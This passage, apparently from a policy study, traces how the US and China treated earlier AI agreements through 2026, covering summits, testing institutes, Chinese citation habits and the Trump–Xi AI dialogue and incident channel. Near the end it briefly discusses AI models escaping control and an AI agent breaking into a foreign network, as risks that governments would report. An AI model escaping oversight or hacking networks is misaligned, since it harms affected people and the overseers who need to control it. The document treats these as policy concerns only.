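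Neither refusal cancels the 2023 REAIM call to action. The governments at A Coruña explicitly built on that text, and the United States and China did not publicly object to it. But a negotiator can't present "loss of control" in a military setting as wording that both countries have accepted. RSIS doubts there will be another REAIM summit. If the summits end, the call to action will probably fall into disuse.

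### The New Delhi declaration

Two weeks after A Coruña, India hosted the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), Kratsios, who led the American delegation, welcomed the summits' move from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but suspected that the change was mostly cosmetic. He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that focusing on "safety and speculative risks" would protect established companies from competition and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He also repeated that "we totally reject global governance of AI", and warned other countries against international efforts that were "purely symbolic".

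The United States then endorsed the summit's declaration, which is non-binding and almost entirely symbolic. The Indian government published it on February 21, a day late, to collect as many signatories as possible, according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that both the United States and China had endorsed it by then. Both countries are on the list that an Indian embassy published with the full text (AI Impact Summit, 2026). The list has 87 countries, including Britain and Russia, as well as the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Later additions brought the total to 91 by February 24, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

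This was the first text in the Bletchley summit series that both the United States and China had endorsed since the Bletchley Declaration. China had not joined the Seoul texts, and the United States had refused to sign in Paris.

The declaration contains almost nothing on risk, and the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it. In one short section on "secure and trusted AI", the participants noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognized the value of voluntary measures led by industry. They did not mention loss of control or any other danger. Most of the text is about access to AI, skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration.

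Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, told AFP that American support "tells you what kind of agenda it is", meaning one that AI companies approve of. That may be too harsh on India, which had its own reasons to care about access and development. But Kak was probably right about why Washington could accept the text. In New Delhi the administration showed that it was willing in principle to endorse non-binding AI declarations, even alongside China. This supports the view that it refused to sign the Paris statement because of its content.

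The declaration does not reinforce the Bletchley wording on control. It does not mention Bletchley, Seoul, Paris or the UN resolutions, and refers only to "existing international and other initiatives". It would have been natural for the fourth summit in a series to cite the first. The omission suggests that the Bletchley Declaration had become less useful as a starting point for large summits, though it does not end any signatory's commitment. The United States was not solely responsible for the omission, since China and the other endorsers accepted it too, and India, as host, had wanted a summit about the benefits of AI.

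### The network of AI institutes

The promises made at Seoul in May 2024 fared better. That November, government institutes that test AI models launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. China has never been a member. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) affirmed the Seoul statement on safety science and described the members as technical organizations that aimed "to advance AI safety".

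In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*; the United States had been the first chair. The British government attributed the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and did not mention American wishes. But both countries had already removed "safety" from their own institutes' names, and the new name must have been easier for the Trump administration to accept.

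American work remained important to the network. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, the members presented their first joint guidance, which is for outside groups that test AI models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, make results comparable, and draw out a model's full abilities so that testers don't underestimate them. It builds most notably on a publication by NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

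The United States and its partners promised in Seoul to make their testing methods compatible, and this guidance is a step toward that. CAISI's instructions to resist foreign regulation and seek American dominance in standards did not stop this cooperation. They may even have encouraged it, because guidance based on NIST's work spreads American methods abroad. But comparing tests is a narrower aim than the original one of advancing safety. A good test can show that a model is dangerous, but the institutes cannot make anyone act on the result.

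### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also started a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Bengio chairs it, and a panel of experts nominated by governments comments on drafts. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. In July 2025, the panel still included an American, Abby Warren, a senior lawyer at the Commerce Department, according to the UK government's list of members (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). China's nominee was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

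The second edition, from February 2026, lists 29 countries and three international organizations as represented on the panel (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They include every country and organization on the July 2025 list except the United States. Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final report. China remained on the panel, and two scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were among the senior advisers. Many researchers at American universities worked on the report, but they did not represent the American government.

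Supporting the report would have committed the United States to almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues state that the panel gave only technical feedback, and that the report does not endorse any policy or necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. They also use the Bletchley Declaration, including its reference to "issues of control", to explain the report's scope, and they include a chapter on loss of control. China, but not the United States, was therefore represented in a project that still uses this part of the declaration.

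This departs more directly from Bletchley than the refusal to sign in Paris did, because the governments at Bletchley had resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks. The administration gave no public reason, so it is unclear whether it disliked the findings, the word "safety" or international projects in general. But absence from one edition is weak evidence that it had rejected the whole declaration, especially while American officials were working with other governments on how to test the same models.

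### The withdrawals of January 2026

On January 7, 2026, between the renaming of the institutes' network and the vote on the UN panel, Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organizations. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), 31 were UN entities, and American agencies were to stop participating in and funding all 66. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), followed the review of international organizations and treaties that Trump had begun in February 2025.

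The Bletchley Declaration, the Lima statement and the UN resolutions could not have been among the 66 organizations, because they are texts. The institutes' network and the Global Dialogue were evidently not among them either, since the United States was still counted as a member of the network months later and Strickland spoke in Geneva in July. The administration objected to the scientific panel through a vote in the Assembly five weeks after the order.

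When the administration reviewed international organizations for ones to leave, it apparently did not choose the AI bodies. This is some evidence that it was content to stay in them, though leaving them would save less money and staff than leaving a large organization. The list of organizations to leave may also grow. Santos, reporting for the tax research group IBFD, noted that the administration was still reviewing other organizations, conventions and treaties.

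Washington has meanwhile put more effort into groups it leads. In December 2025 it used a non-binding declaration to launch Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other AI inputs. At a second summit in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favor of a "pro-growth" approach to AI, according to Tanner and colleagues. The same month Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he said American officials were talking to allies about coordinating their responses to certain national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

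## How Chinese documents cite or pass over the earlier texts

China and the United States both endorsed six of the 2023 and 2024 texts, so Chinese officials could quote any of these when American policy seemed to depart from it. They regularly do this with the communiqués on Taiwan, but rarely with the AI texts. In five leading statements of China's policy on international AI governance, from October 2023 to August 2026, officials named only two of the six: the Global Digital Compact and China's own General Assembly resolution, 78/311. They used both to argue for a larger UN role and more help for developing countries. They did not name the Bletchley Declaration, the American-drafted resolution 78/265 or the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

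### Which texts Chinese officials name

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is the oldest of the five statements and appeared about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The ministry called for a testing system based on risk levels, opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and supported talks at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. The only one of the six shared texts that existed by then was the REAIM call to action on military AI, which China had joined that February. The ministry asked major countries to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI but did not mention the call to action.

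The second statement came from the World AI Conference, which the Chinese government organizes every year in Shanghai. In July 2024 the participants adopted a declaration, published as the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), which supports the UN as "the main channel" for governing AI. The General Assembly had adopted resolution 78/311 on the Monday of the same week. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024), a *China Daily* report on Premier Li Qiang's opening speech, mentioned the vote. The declaration does not mention the resolution or any other earlier text. This omission doesn't show that China had lost interest in its own resolution after three days, since the organizers may have finished the wording before the vote. The omission of Bletchley is therefore also weak evidence about China's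 interest in that agreement.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, came out on July 26, three days after America's AI Action Plan. It is the first of the five documents to name an earlier AI text. The ministry began with a call to "deliver on the commitments" in the UN's Pact for the Future and its annex, the Global Digital Compact, and gave the compact its own section. There it again asked for the UN to be the main channel, and it backed the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue a month before the General Assembly set them up. The next section covers capacity-building, the whole subject of resolution 78/311, under a heading close to the resolution's title, but the ministry did not name the resolution.

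The Chinese version of the plan is slightly looser about the compact than the official English. In the Chinese text reproduced by the newsletter Sinocism, the ministry wrote of "relevant commitments" (*youguan chengnuo*), and the English omits "relevant". Chinese officials use this word so often that it may mean nothing here, but Beijing could still use it to argue that some of the compact's commitments were not relevant.

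China's representative then sent the text of the plan to the UN secretary-general on July 30, and the UN circulated it as a General Assembly document, according to the Spanish version of the covering letter, the United Nations' *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (2025).

Resolution 78/311 first appears by name in the two statements from 2026. One is the chair's statement from that July's conference in Shanghai, which the Chinese news site Jiemian published in full (*Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). The chair wanted countries to "persist in implementing" the resolution because progress toward the UN's development goals had stalled. The chair also supported the UN panel and the Dialogue, but did not mention the compact in which governments had first called for them. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had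 mentioned the compact at the opening ceremony and described partnership as central to it (Guterres, 2026).

The last of the five is *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (Sun, 2026), a speech given in August 2026 at a UN meeting in Xi'an, China. Sun, who works at China's foreign ministry, named both texts. He listed resolution 78/311 among the actions he offered as proof that China "always honors its commitments", and praised Guterres's work on the compact.

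The table shows which of five earlier texts each statement names. A dash means that the earlier text did not exist yet.

| Chinese statement | Bletchley | 78/265 | 78/311 | Global Digital Compact | Lima | Purpose of the citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023) | – | – | – | – | – | None |
| Shanghai Declaration (July 2024) | No | No | No | – | – | None |
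| Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025) | No | No | No | Yes | No | To call for the compact's fulfillment, with the UN as main channel |
| Chair's statement, Shanghai (July 2026) | No | No | Yes | No | No | To call for more help for developing countries |
| Sun Xiaobo's speech (August 2026) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | To show that China keeps its promises, and to support the UN's role |

The table weakly supports the common expectation that Beijing prefers UN texts, above all its own resolution, to the Bletchley Declaration. None of the four statements made after Bletchley names it, and two of them name resolution 78/311. Two of the three statements made after the compact name the compact. These numbers are small, and omissions seem to be partly due to chance. The chair in Shanghai left out the compact in July 2026 and Sun mentioned it again a month later, although Chinese policy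 had presumably not changed in between.

Chinese officials mention neither Bletchley nor UN resolution 78/265, which China co-sponsored, so a text's UN origin is also not enough for them to cite it. Their silence on Lima is less significant, because most of these statements came from conferences on civilian AI and development, where a Chinese official would be unlikely to bring up nuclear weapons.

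Chinese diplomats have cited the earlier texts more readily in documents they negotiated with other governments. In resolution 78/311, for which they wanted American support, they reaffirmed the American resolution, and in Paris they endorsed a statement that commended the Bletchley summit. So Chinese officials have no rule against naming these texts, but they do it when other governments want it and they lose nothing by it, and leave the texts out when they write alone.

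For readers at home, officials and state media usually trace China's diplomacy back to Xi Jinping. Li (2024), in *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation*, a report for the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, called resolution 78/311 the UN's "first-of-its-kind resolution on AI cooperation" and said it embodied the principles of the 2023 Initiative. The American resolution, adopted three months earlier, had also encouraged cooperation. In November 2025 China sent a UN commission a paper on science and technology in the age of AI that began with the text of the Initiative, by then two years old (UNCTAD, *Contribution by China*, 2025). Sun listed only Chinese achievements, beginning with the Initiative and ending with the World AI Cooperation Organization, the new body in Shanghai.

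### The same concern in China's own words

Chinese officials do not name Bletchley, but they often raise one of its main concerns, keeping AI under control. In the 2023 Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wanted developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The governments at Bletchley also linked unpredictable models to problems of control. The Chinese phrase covers AI in general, so it addresses control risk and is much broader than the Lima statement.

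Officials have used similar language since. At the Shanghai conference in 2024, the science minister, Yin Hejun, said there was a clear consensus that AI must always be "subject to human oversight", the government's Belt and Road Portal reported. In his speech at the 2026 conference, which Sun quoted, Xi used the stronger formula that countries must "ensure that AI remains under human control at all times", and the chair's statement repeats it. The exception is the 2025 Action Plan, in which the ministry wrote only of "controllability" and asked for risk assessments, better interpretability and ways to trace how AI services behave.

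China used this language before the Bletchley Declaration, so these sentences do not count as reaffirmations of it. China's UN ambassador spoke of human control over AI systems at the Security Council in July 2023, according to the summary in AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023). A Chinese official who uses the phrase in 2026 is repeating a Chinese position that the declaration happened to match. The two governments may still agree in substance, but an American negotiator could not use the phrase to show that China stands by the declaration.

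The five Chinese statements also lack Bletchley's warning that advanced models might do catastrophic harm that nobody intended. Officials set human control as a goal but said little about how people might lose it. They have been more willing to discuss dangers that involve an attacker. In Shanghai in 2026, the chair named threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and Sun said that some models could reportedly attack critical infrastructure.

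The 2026 chair's statement is in some ways more definite than the Bletchley Declaration about what companies should do. According to Jiemian's text, the leading AI companies should develop their technology "with prudence", equip large language models with guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, should have clearly defined authority to make decisions, limits on their behavior, and mechanisms that trace what they do and warn of risks. Some of this resembles the Seoul ministers' statement of 2024, which China did not endorse. These are only recommendations in a chair's statement, and China has not promised the United States that it will follow them.

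Translation makes the comparison harder because Chinese has one ordinary word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". In an article by the Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian, the English version has "AI safety and security" where the Chinese has *rengong zhineng anquan*. When American officials switched from "AI safety" to "security" in 2025, the change was much less visible in Chinese. Beijing could therefore keep its own vocabulary when dealing with an administration that disliked the English word "safety".

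### Complaints about American conduct

The Chinese government is not known to have accused the United States of breaking any of the AI commitments, though it has had chances to. In February 2026 the United States voted against the scientific panel that both governments had accepted in the Global Digital Compact. Six months later, at a UN meeting, Sun praised the panel and the Dialogue but did not mention the vote. He warned against letting "individual countries and a small number of enterprises" monopolize AI resources, but did not name a country or mention a broken promise.

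Most Chinese complaints about American AI policy concern trade. In July 2024, Ambassador Fu Cong came close to citing a shared text when he complained about American investment restrictions, but he did not say that Washington was violating the resolution adopted that day. In the summer of 2026, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, China's commerce ministry complained of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

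A Chinese scholar has judged American conduct on military AI by the law instead of the earlier texts. Yang (2026), in *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*, interviewed Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University for *China Daily* about the US government's dispute with the American AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the government use its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Jiang argued that the American push to build AI into the armed forces could encourage an arms race and conflict with international law and ethical principles. He wanted governments to agree soon on "red lines" for military AI.

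The harshest recent criticism of American AI policy came on August 30, 2026, from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The two governments were then preparing to hold talks on AI before Xi's visit to the United States in late September. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported the account's conditions for the talks and said it often signals official thinking. The account said Washington must prove that its AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before "substantive" discussions could take place. It also said the participants must jointly distinguish "genuine security threats" from "mere technological competition".

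Yuyuan Tantian's (2026) post, "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease", was largely an attack on that company. It recalled that China's industry ministry had accused Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, of sending users' location and identity information to remote servers without their consent. Bloomberg reported that the account also claimed Washington was trying to make its safety boundaries "the default rules for the entire world". The post dismissed American proposals on "control" as a way to make China accept an order that American companies had helped to define.

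The closest thing to an accusation of breach is the account's charge that the US government had "repeatedly retreated" from guarding security boundaries. But the charge was about what a government ought to do, and in the passages Bloomberg quoted, the account did not link it to any US promise. The Bletchley Declaration would have helped its case. The declaration encourages developers to be open about dangerous capabilities, which is close to the disclosure the account demanded. Both countries had also accepted it, which was relevant to the account's complaint that the United States drew its boundaries alone.

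Officials can ignore a media account's post if it becomes inconvenient, because it is not a government position. The conditions were probably a bargaining position. Taken literally, the first would require the United States to have audit rules for AI companies that it could show to China, and the Trump administration had spent much of 2025 opposing such regulation. The word "substantive" meant that Chinese officials could still attend a meeting and call it preliminary.

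### What scholars at Fudan and Tsinghua make of the earlier agreements

Chinese scholars discuss the earlier agreements much more freely than officials do, and they value the Lima statement most. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Sun Chenghao wrote that Biden and Xi had drawn "a clear red line" in Lima. He called the consensus a solid foundation for the next stage of cooperation, and thought Trump's wish to be seen as a peace president made the consensus easier to extend.

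Sun Chenghao suggested that China and the United States could persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, or promote it jointly at the UN. They could also extend it from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, or divide nuclear operations into separate steps and look for the risks of using AI in each. He regarded a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications as unrealistic. His first suggestion overlooks the wider promise that Britain and France made with the United States in 2022, so China would be asking those two countries to accept less than they had already promised.

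The scholars do not always quote the Lima wording accurately. The presidents affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sun Chenghao described the principle as keeping nuclear weapons "always under human control", and Qi Haotian of Peking University, in the same collection, wrote that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons. Both versions are broader, since they could cover how a missile is guarded, moved or guided as well as the order to fire it. If Chinese officials began to use the broader wording, American negotiators would have to decide whether to treat it as a restatement or a new proposal.

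Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai kept closer to the text. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, they asked in *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) whether he and Xi would "uphold or expand" the Lima consensus. They evidently did not think it had ended with Biden's presidency, but they did not take its renewal for granted. They took a similar view of the AI talks the two governments had begun in Geneva in 2024. The second round had not taken place after Trump's return, they wrote, "but the high-level consensus remains".

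A second Fudan University analysis, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written after the visit, described the Geneva process as "effectively at a standstill" since early 2025. It connected the lapse with Trump's inauguration but did not accuse him of breaking a promise. It considered what happened to American controls on advanced chips the best test of each side's sincerity, because outsiders could check it. It said the two governments would "resume" the dialogue, although the foreign ministry statement it quoted said only that the leaders had agreed to "launch" one, passing over the Geneva round.

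The Bletchley Declaration gets less attention. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University discussed it directly in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (2024), written for the English-language site East Asia Forum. She judged China's position "largely consistent" with the declaration, especially on international cooperation. She thought it differed in its emphasis on opposing ideological divisions and on each country's right to choose its own path of development. She presented the declaration as one of several compatible initiatives and did not suggest that it bound China or that China had helped to write it.

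Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has argued for cooperation on AI safety without citing the earlier texts. In her essay for the June 2026 collection, she wrote that "some foundations already exist" and gave the unofficial dialogues between Chinese and American experts as her example. In August, she published *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026), the Chinese version of an article for the American magazine *Foreign Policy*. It mentions the Geneva meeting but not Bletchley or Lima. In it, she proposed organizing the new talks around three kinds of danger: misuse of AI, malfunctions of advanced systems, and risks to society as a whole. She took these categories from the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit.

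These writers are well informed but do not speak for the government. The Tsinghua center does research for the foreign ministry, and both groups often write in English for foreign readers, whom they may want to reassure. Their essays show that a Chinese specialist can publicly treat Lima as a continuing commitment, but not whether the officials who would negotiate with Washington see it that way.

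### Why officials pass over Bletchley

Chinese documents may pass over Bletchley partly because it was a British summit. China was only a guest there and had no part in the talks on testing models. Chinese officials object to exclusive groups, and Cai contrasted China's approach with cooperation that depends on "membership". She also admitted that China had long lagged behind in building international mechanisms, which gives it a reason to promote its own. But none of this explains why the documents also pass over resolution 78/265, which came from the UN. Nor has China avoided the summit series that began at Bletchley, since it endorsed the declarations from Paris and New Delhi.

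China's preference for the UN explains more. In the General Assembly it can count on the support of many developing countries, and no single host decides who attends. The Global Digital Compact led to the UN panel and the Dialogue, so officials who want those bodies to succeed have a practical reason to cite it. Qi noted that China's white paper on arms control takes a similar position, listing AI with outer space and cyberspace as new areas in which all countries should help make the rules. But this preference does not explain why officials pass over the American resolution, which has the same UN status. They may avoid it because of its passage on human rights, which Beijing accepted in 2024 and probably does not want to repeat.

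Chinese officials may avoid the Lima statement because it also constrains China. If Beijing cited the statement regularly, other governments could ask how China keeps people in control of its nuclear forces, and Sun Chenghao thinks openness about such forces is hard to achieve in the near term. The same explanation is unconvincing for the Bletchley Declaration, because its promises are weak and Chinese officials have asked for risk-based testing, traceable systems and human control in their own documents.

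China's record at other meetings may also discourage its officials from citing the earlier texts. China did not endorse the Seoul ministers' statement in 2024, and it did not join the American-led declaration on military AI or the REAIM documents of 2024 and 2026. An official who quoted Bletchley on "issues of control" would invite the question of why China had not endorsed the Seoul statement, which described the same risk more fully six months later. The Trump administration was unlikely to ask, since it had little enthusiasm for the Seoul texts either, but Britain or South Korea might.

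The most convincing explanation is that citing the earlier texts would have gained China very little. At conferences with developing countries, China's own resolution makes a better impression than a British declaration about frontier risks. Quoting a Biden-era text would have been unlikely to persuade Trump's officials. China also does not need the Bletchley Declaration to support its demand for human control, because it had already made that demand. It has more reason to cite the Taiwan communiqués, which contain American concessions it could not get again.

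That calculation could change if the two governments tried to draft a detailed text on control risk, because the Bletchley Declaration has the only wording on it that both have accepted. They had not reached that point at the end of August 2026, when Xiao wrote that Beijing had "yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the talks and that the American side was therefore proposing much of the agenda.

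## Washington's return to AI risk in 2026 and the Trump–Xi understandings

In the summer of 2026, American officials were proposing topics for AI talks with Beijing, and the Trump administration was supervising American AI companies much more closely than it had a year earlier. Trump still dismissed much of the concern about AI, so his government returned to the subject unevenly, with officials often going further than he did.

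### Early access to American models

In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order and a national security directive on AI. The order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis in the American law and national security publication Lawfare, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

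Early access to AI models resembles the testing that governments called for in 2023 and 2024. The General Assembly encouraged testing before deployment in resolution 78/265, and the United States joined a smaller group that discussed such testing at Bletchley. Seventeen months after Trump revoked Biden's rule on reporting test results, his officials wanted early access to the models themselves.

On openness, the June measures were further from the earlier texts. The governments at Bletchley had encouraged openness about dangerous capabilities, and the ministers in Seoul had wanted thresholds for severe risks. According to the news site The Information, the Trump administration was refusing in early November 2026 to disclose information about its framework. Outsiders therefore could not tell what dangers the testers were looking for, including whether loss of control was one of them, or what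 result would delay a release.

Export controls are also an odd way to take a model off the market. Governments normally use them to keep technology away from foreign buyers, and none of the 2023 and 2024 texts suggested using them for this purpose. The administration was thus willing to act more forcefully than those texts anticipated, and with less explanation.

American negotiators could cite the June measures when Chinese commentators asked whether Washington regulated its own companies, as the state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian did in August. The framework was a partial answer, but it could hardly reassure Beijing while the administration kept the details from the American public.

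### Beijing in May and New York in September

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced this on May 19 in reply to a question at his daily briefing. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he described the presidents' exchanges on AI as constructive and called the two countries "leading AI powers" that needed to develop the technology and improve its governance. The state news agency's short report includes no date or agenda for the talks, and no mention of risk or of the meeting on AI the two governments held in Geneva two years earlier.

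Officials held the talks in New York the weekend before Xi's late-September state visit to Washington, as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side, CCTV reported. Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). Chinese state media described it in the customary words "candid, in-depth and constructive" (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

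Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". This wording leaves room for the earlier Geneva talks but treats the New York meeting as the first in a new series. The officials in charge in 2026 were more senior than those in Geneva, and they were responsible for the economy. This gave AI a place in the most active channel between the two governments, but it also exposed the AI talks to any collapse in the trade talks, much as the dialogue on hacking may have suffered from the trade dispute in 2018.

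Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line" for AI safety incidents, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss risks and communication, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). The United States had proposed alerts about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Three days later, the Chinese commerce ministry's spokesman summarized the results, listing agreements on trade and mentioning the AI dialogue, but the reports of his briefing do not include a hotline. Beijing confirmed the hotline on September 26.

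### The Washington visit

At the White House on September 24, Xi said that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that "the development of AI is always under human control". In his public remarks that day, Trump mentioned AI only as one of the subjects he and Xi would discuss, along with security and technology. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described the day's remarks as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

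Trump had been more explicit on social media a few hours earlier. He wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. He also wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Two days before, he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage the technology and reject any global mechanism to control it. Earlier in the month he had called fears about AI a hoax.

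Only the Chinese government promptly published an account of the private talks, which lasted about 90 minutes. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes it at length. Xi said the two countries could compete in AI but might cooperate even more, and should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other. He said they could continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and together prevent "misuse and abuse". He also repeated that "AI must be kept under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry attributed two sentences on AI to Trump, one saying that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and the other that he wanted the two countries to maintain their dialogue and strengthen cooperation.

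By the next morning the White House had not published its own account. The sentences attributed to Trump are compatible with American policy, since he had agreed to a dialogue, but they sound much more like Chinese diplomatic prose than like his post that morning. They do not show that he accepted Xi's point about human control, which the Chinese officials attributed to Xi alone.

### The AI Dialogue and the incident channel

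The firmest result of 2026 came at the end of the visit, when both governments published lists of what they had agreed, with almost identical sentences on AI. The White House wrote that the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", meaning "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI. The seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI". Both governments also announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two versions, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints one after the other, evidently come from one negotiated text.

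The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese foreign ministry said "in November 2026". The difference may be only a matter of drafting, though the American wording would also have allowed an October meeting.

The second difference is over what to call AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced an agreement by both sides to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry published its eight items a few hours after the announcement and did not include this agreement. It continued to write "AI" and called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Xi may have politely accepted Trump's word in conversation, or the American side may have taken a lack of objection for consent.

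The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" (SI) for AI in general, while the governments at A Coruña, like many researchers, used it only for systems far beyond human ability. It could therefore be unclear whether a future promise about "SI" covers every military system that uses AI or only machines that do not yet exist.

In its sentences on the dialogue, neither government mentioned human control or loss of control, or connected the dialogue with Geneva, Bletchley or Lima. "Risks and benefits" is a very neutral subject. In Geneva the two governments had talked about risk and safety. Adding benefits suited both sides in 2026, since Trump wanted to promote the technology and China wanted access to more of it.

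The channel is more concrete, because it is something to build, but Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other. Some people compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which helped Washington and Moscow avoid misreading each other in a crisis. The comparison works best for an incident that one government might mistake for an attack by the other, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign network without its owner's knowledge. An accident inside a company's laboratory fits it less well, because the other government might never discover the accident and the laboratory's own government would have good reasons to keep it secret.

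The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The Chinese list does not connect this memorandum with AI. If an autonomous weapon caused an incident at sea, commanders might well use the military channel and leave the AI channel to civilian officials. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts might make the relationship more durable.

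Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, quickly set limits on the dialogue in a post on X. He supported diplomacy on super intelligence but warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He had taken the same position at the UN a year earlier and in New Delhi in February. A bilateral dialogue is consistent with that position because it gives no international body any authority, and his objections to the UN panel had never ruled out talks with China.

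### Chinese ideas for the November round

In August, Yuyuan Tantian set stiff conditions for any substantive talks. In early October, its *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* discussed what the next round might cover and found the prospects for cooperation better than a few months earlier. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to make progress on specific issues in November.

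The account listed three directions for the talks. The first was a common way of classifying AI risks, starting with what counts as a major risk and which model behaviors count as a serious loss of control. The second was a set of rules for the incident channel, covering which incidents the two sides must report, how quickly, what information they would share, and what would happen if one of them failed to report. The account gave the example of a model that gets out of control or "escapes", which both governments would need to know about at once. The third was for China to take a full part in discussions of AI and for more countries to be heard.

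This is much closer to the concern about control at Bletchley than anything in the official lists of September. Two years after China declined to endorse the Seoul ministers' statement on models that evade human oversight, a Chinese account with access to the negotiators was asking for a shared definition of that danger and duties to report it. The post did not cite Seoul or Bletchley and is not a government position, and the United States has not accepted, in any public document, the idea of penalties for failing to report. But the post suggests that control risk had become a possible subject for negotiation between the two governments for the first time since Biden left office.

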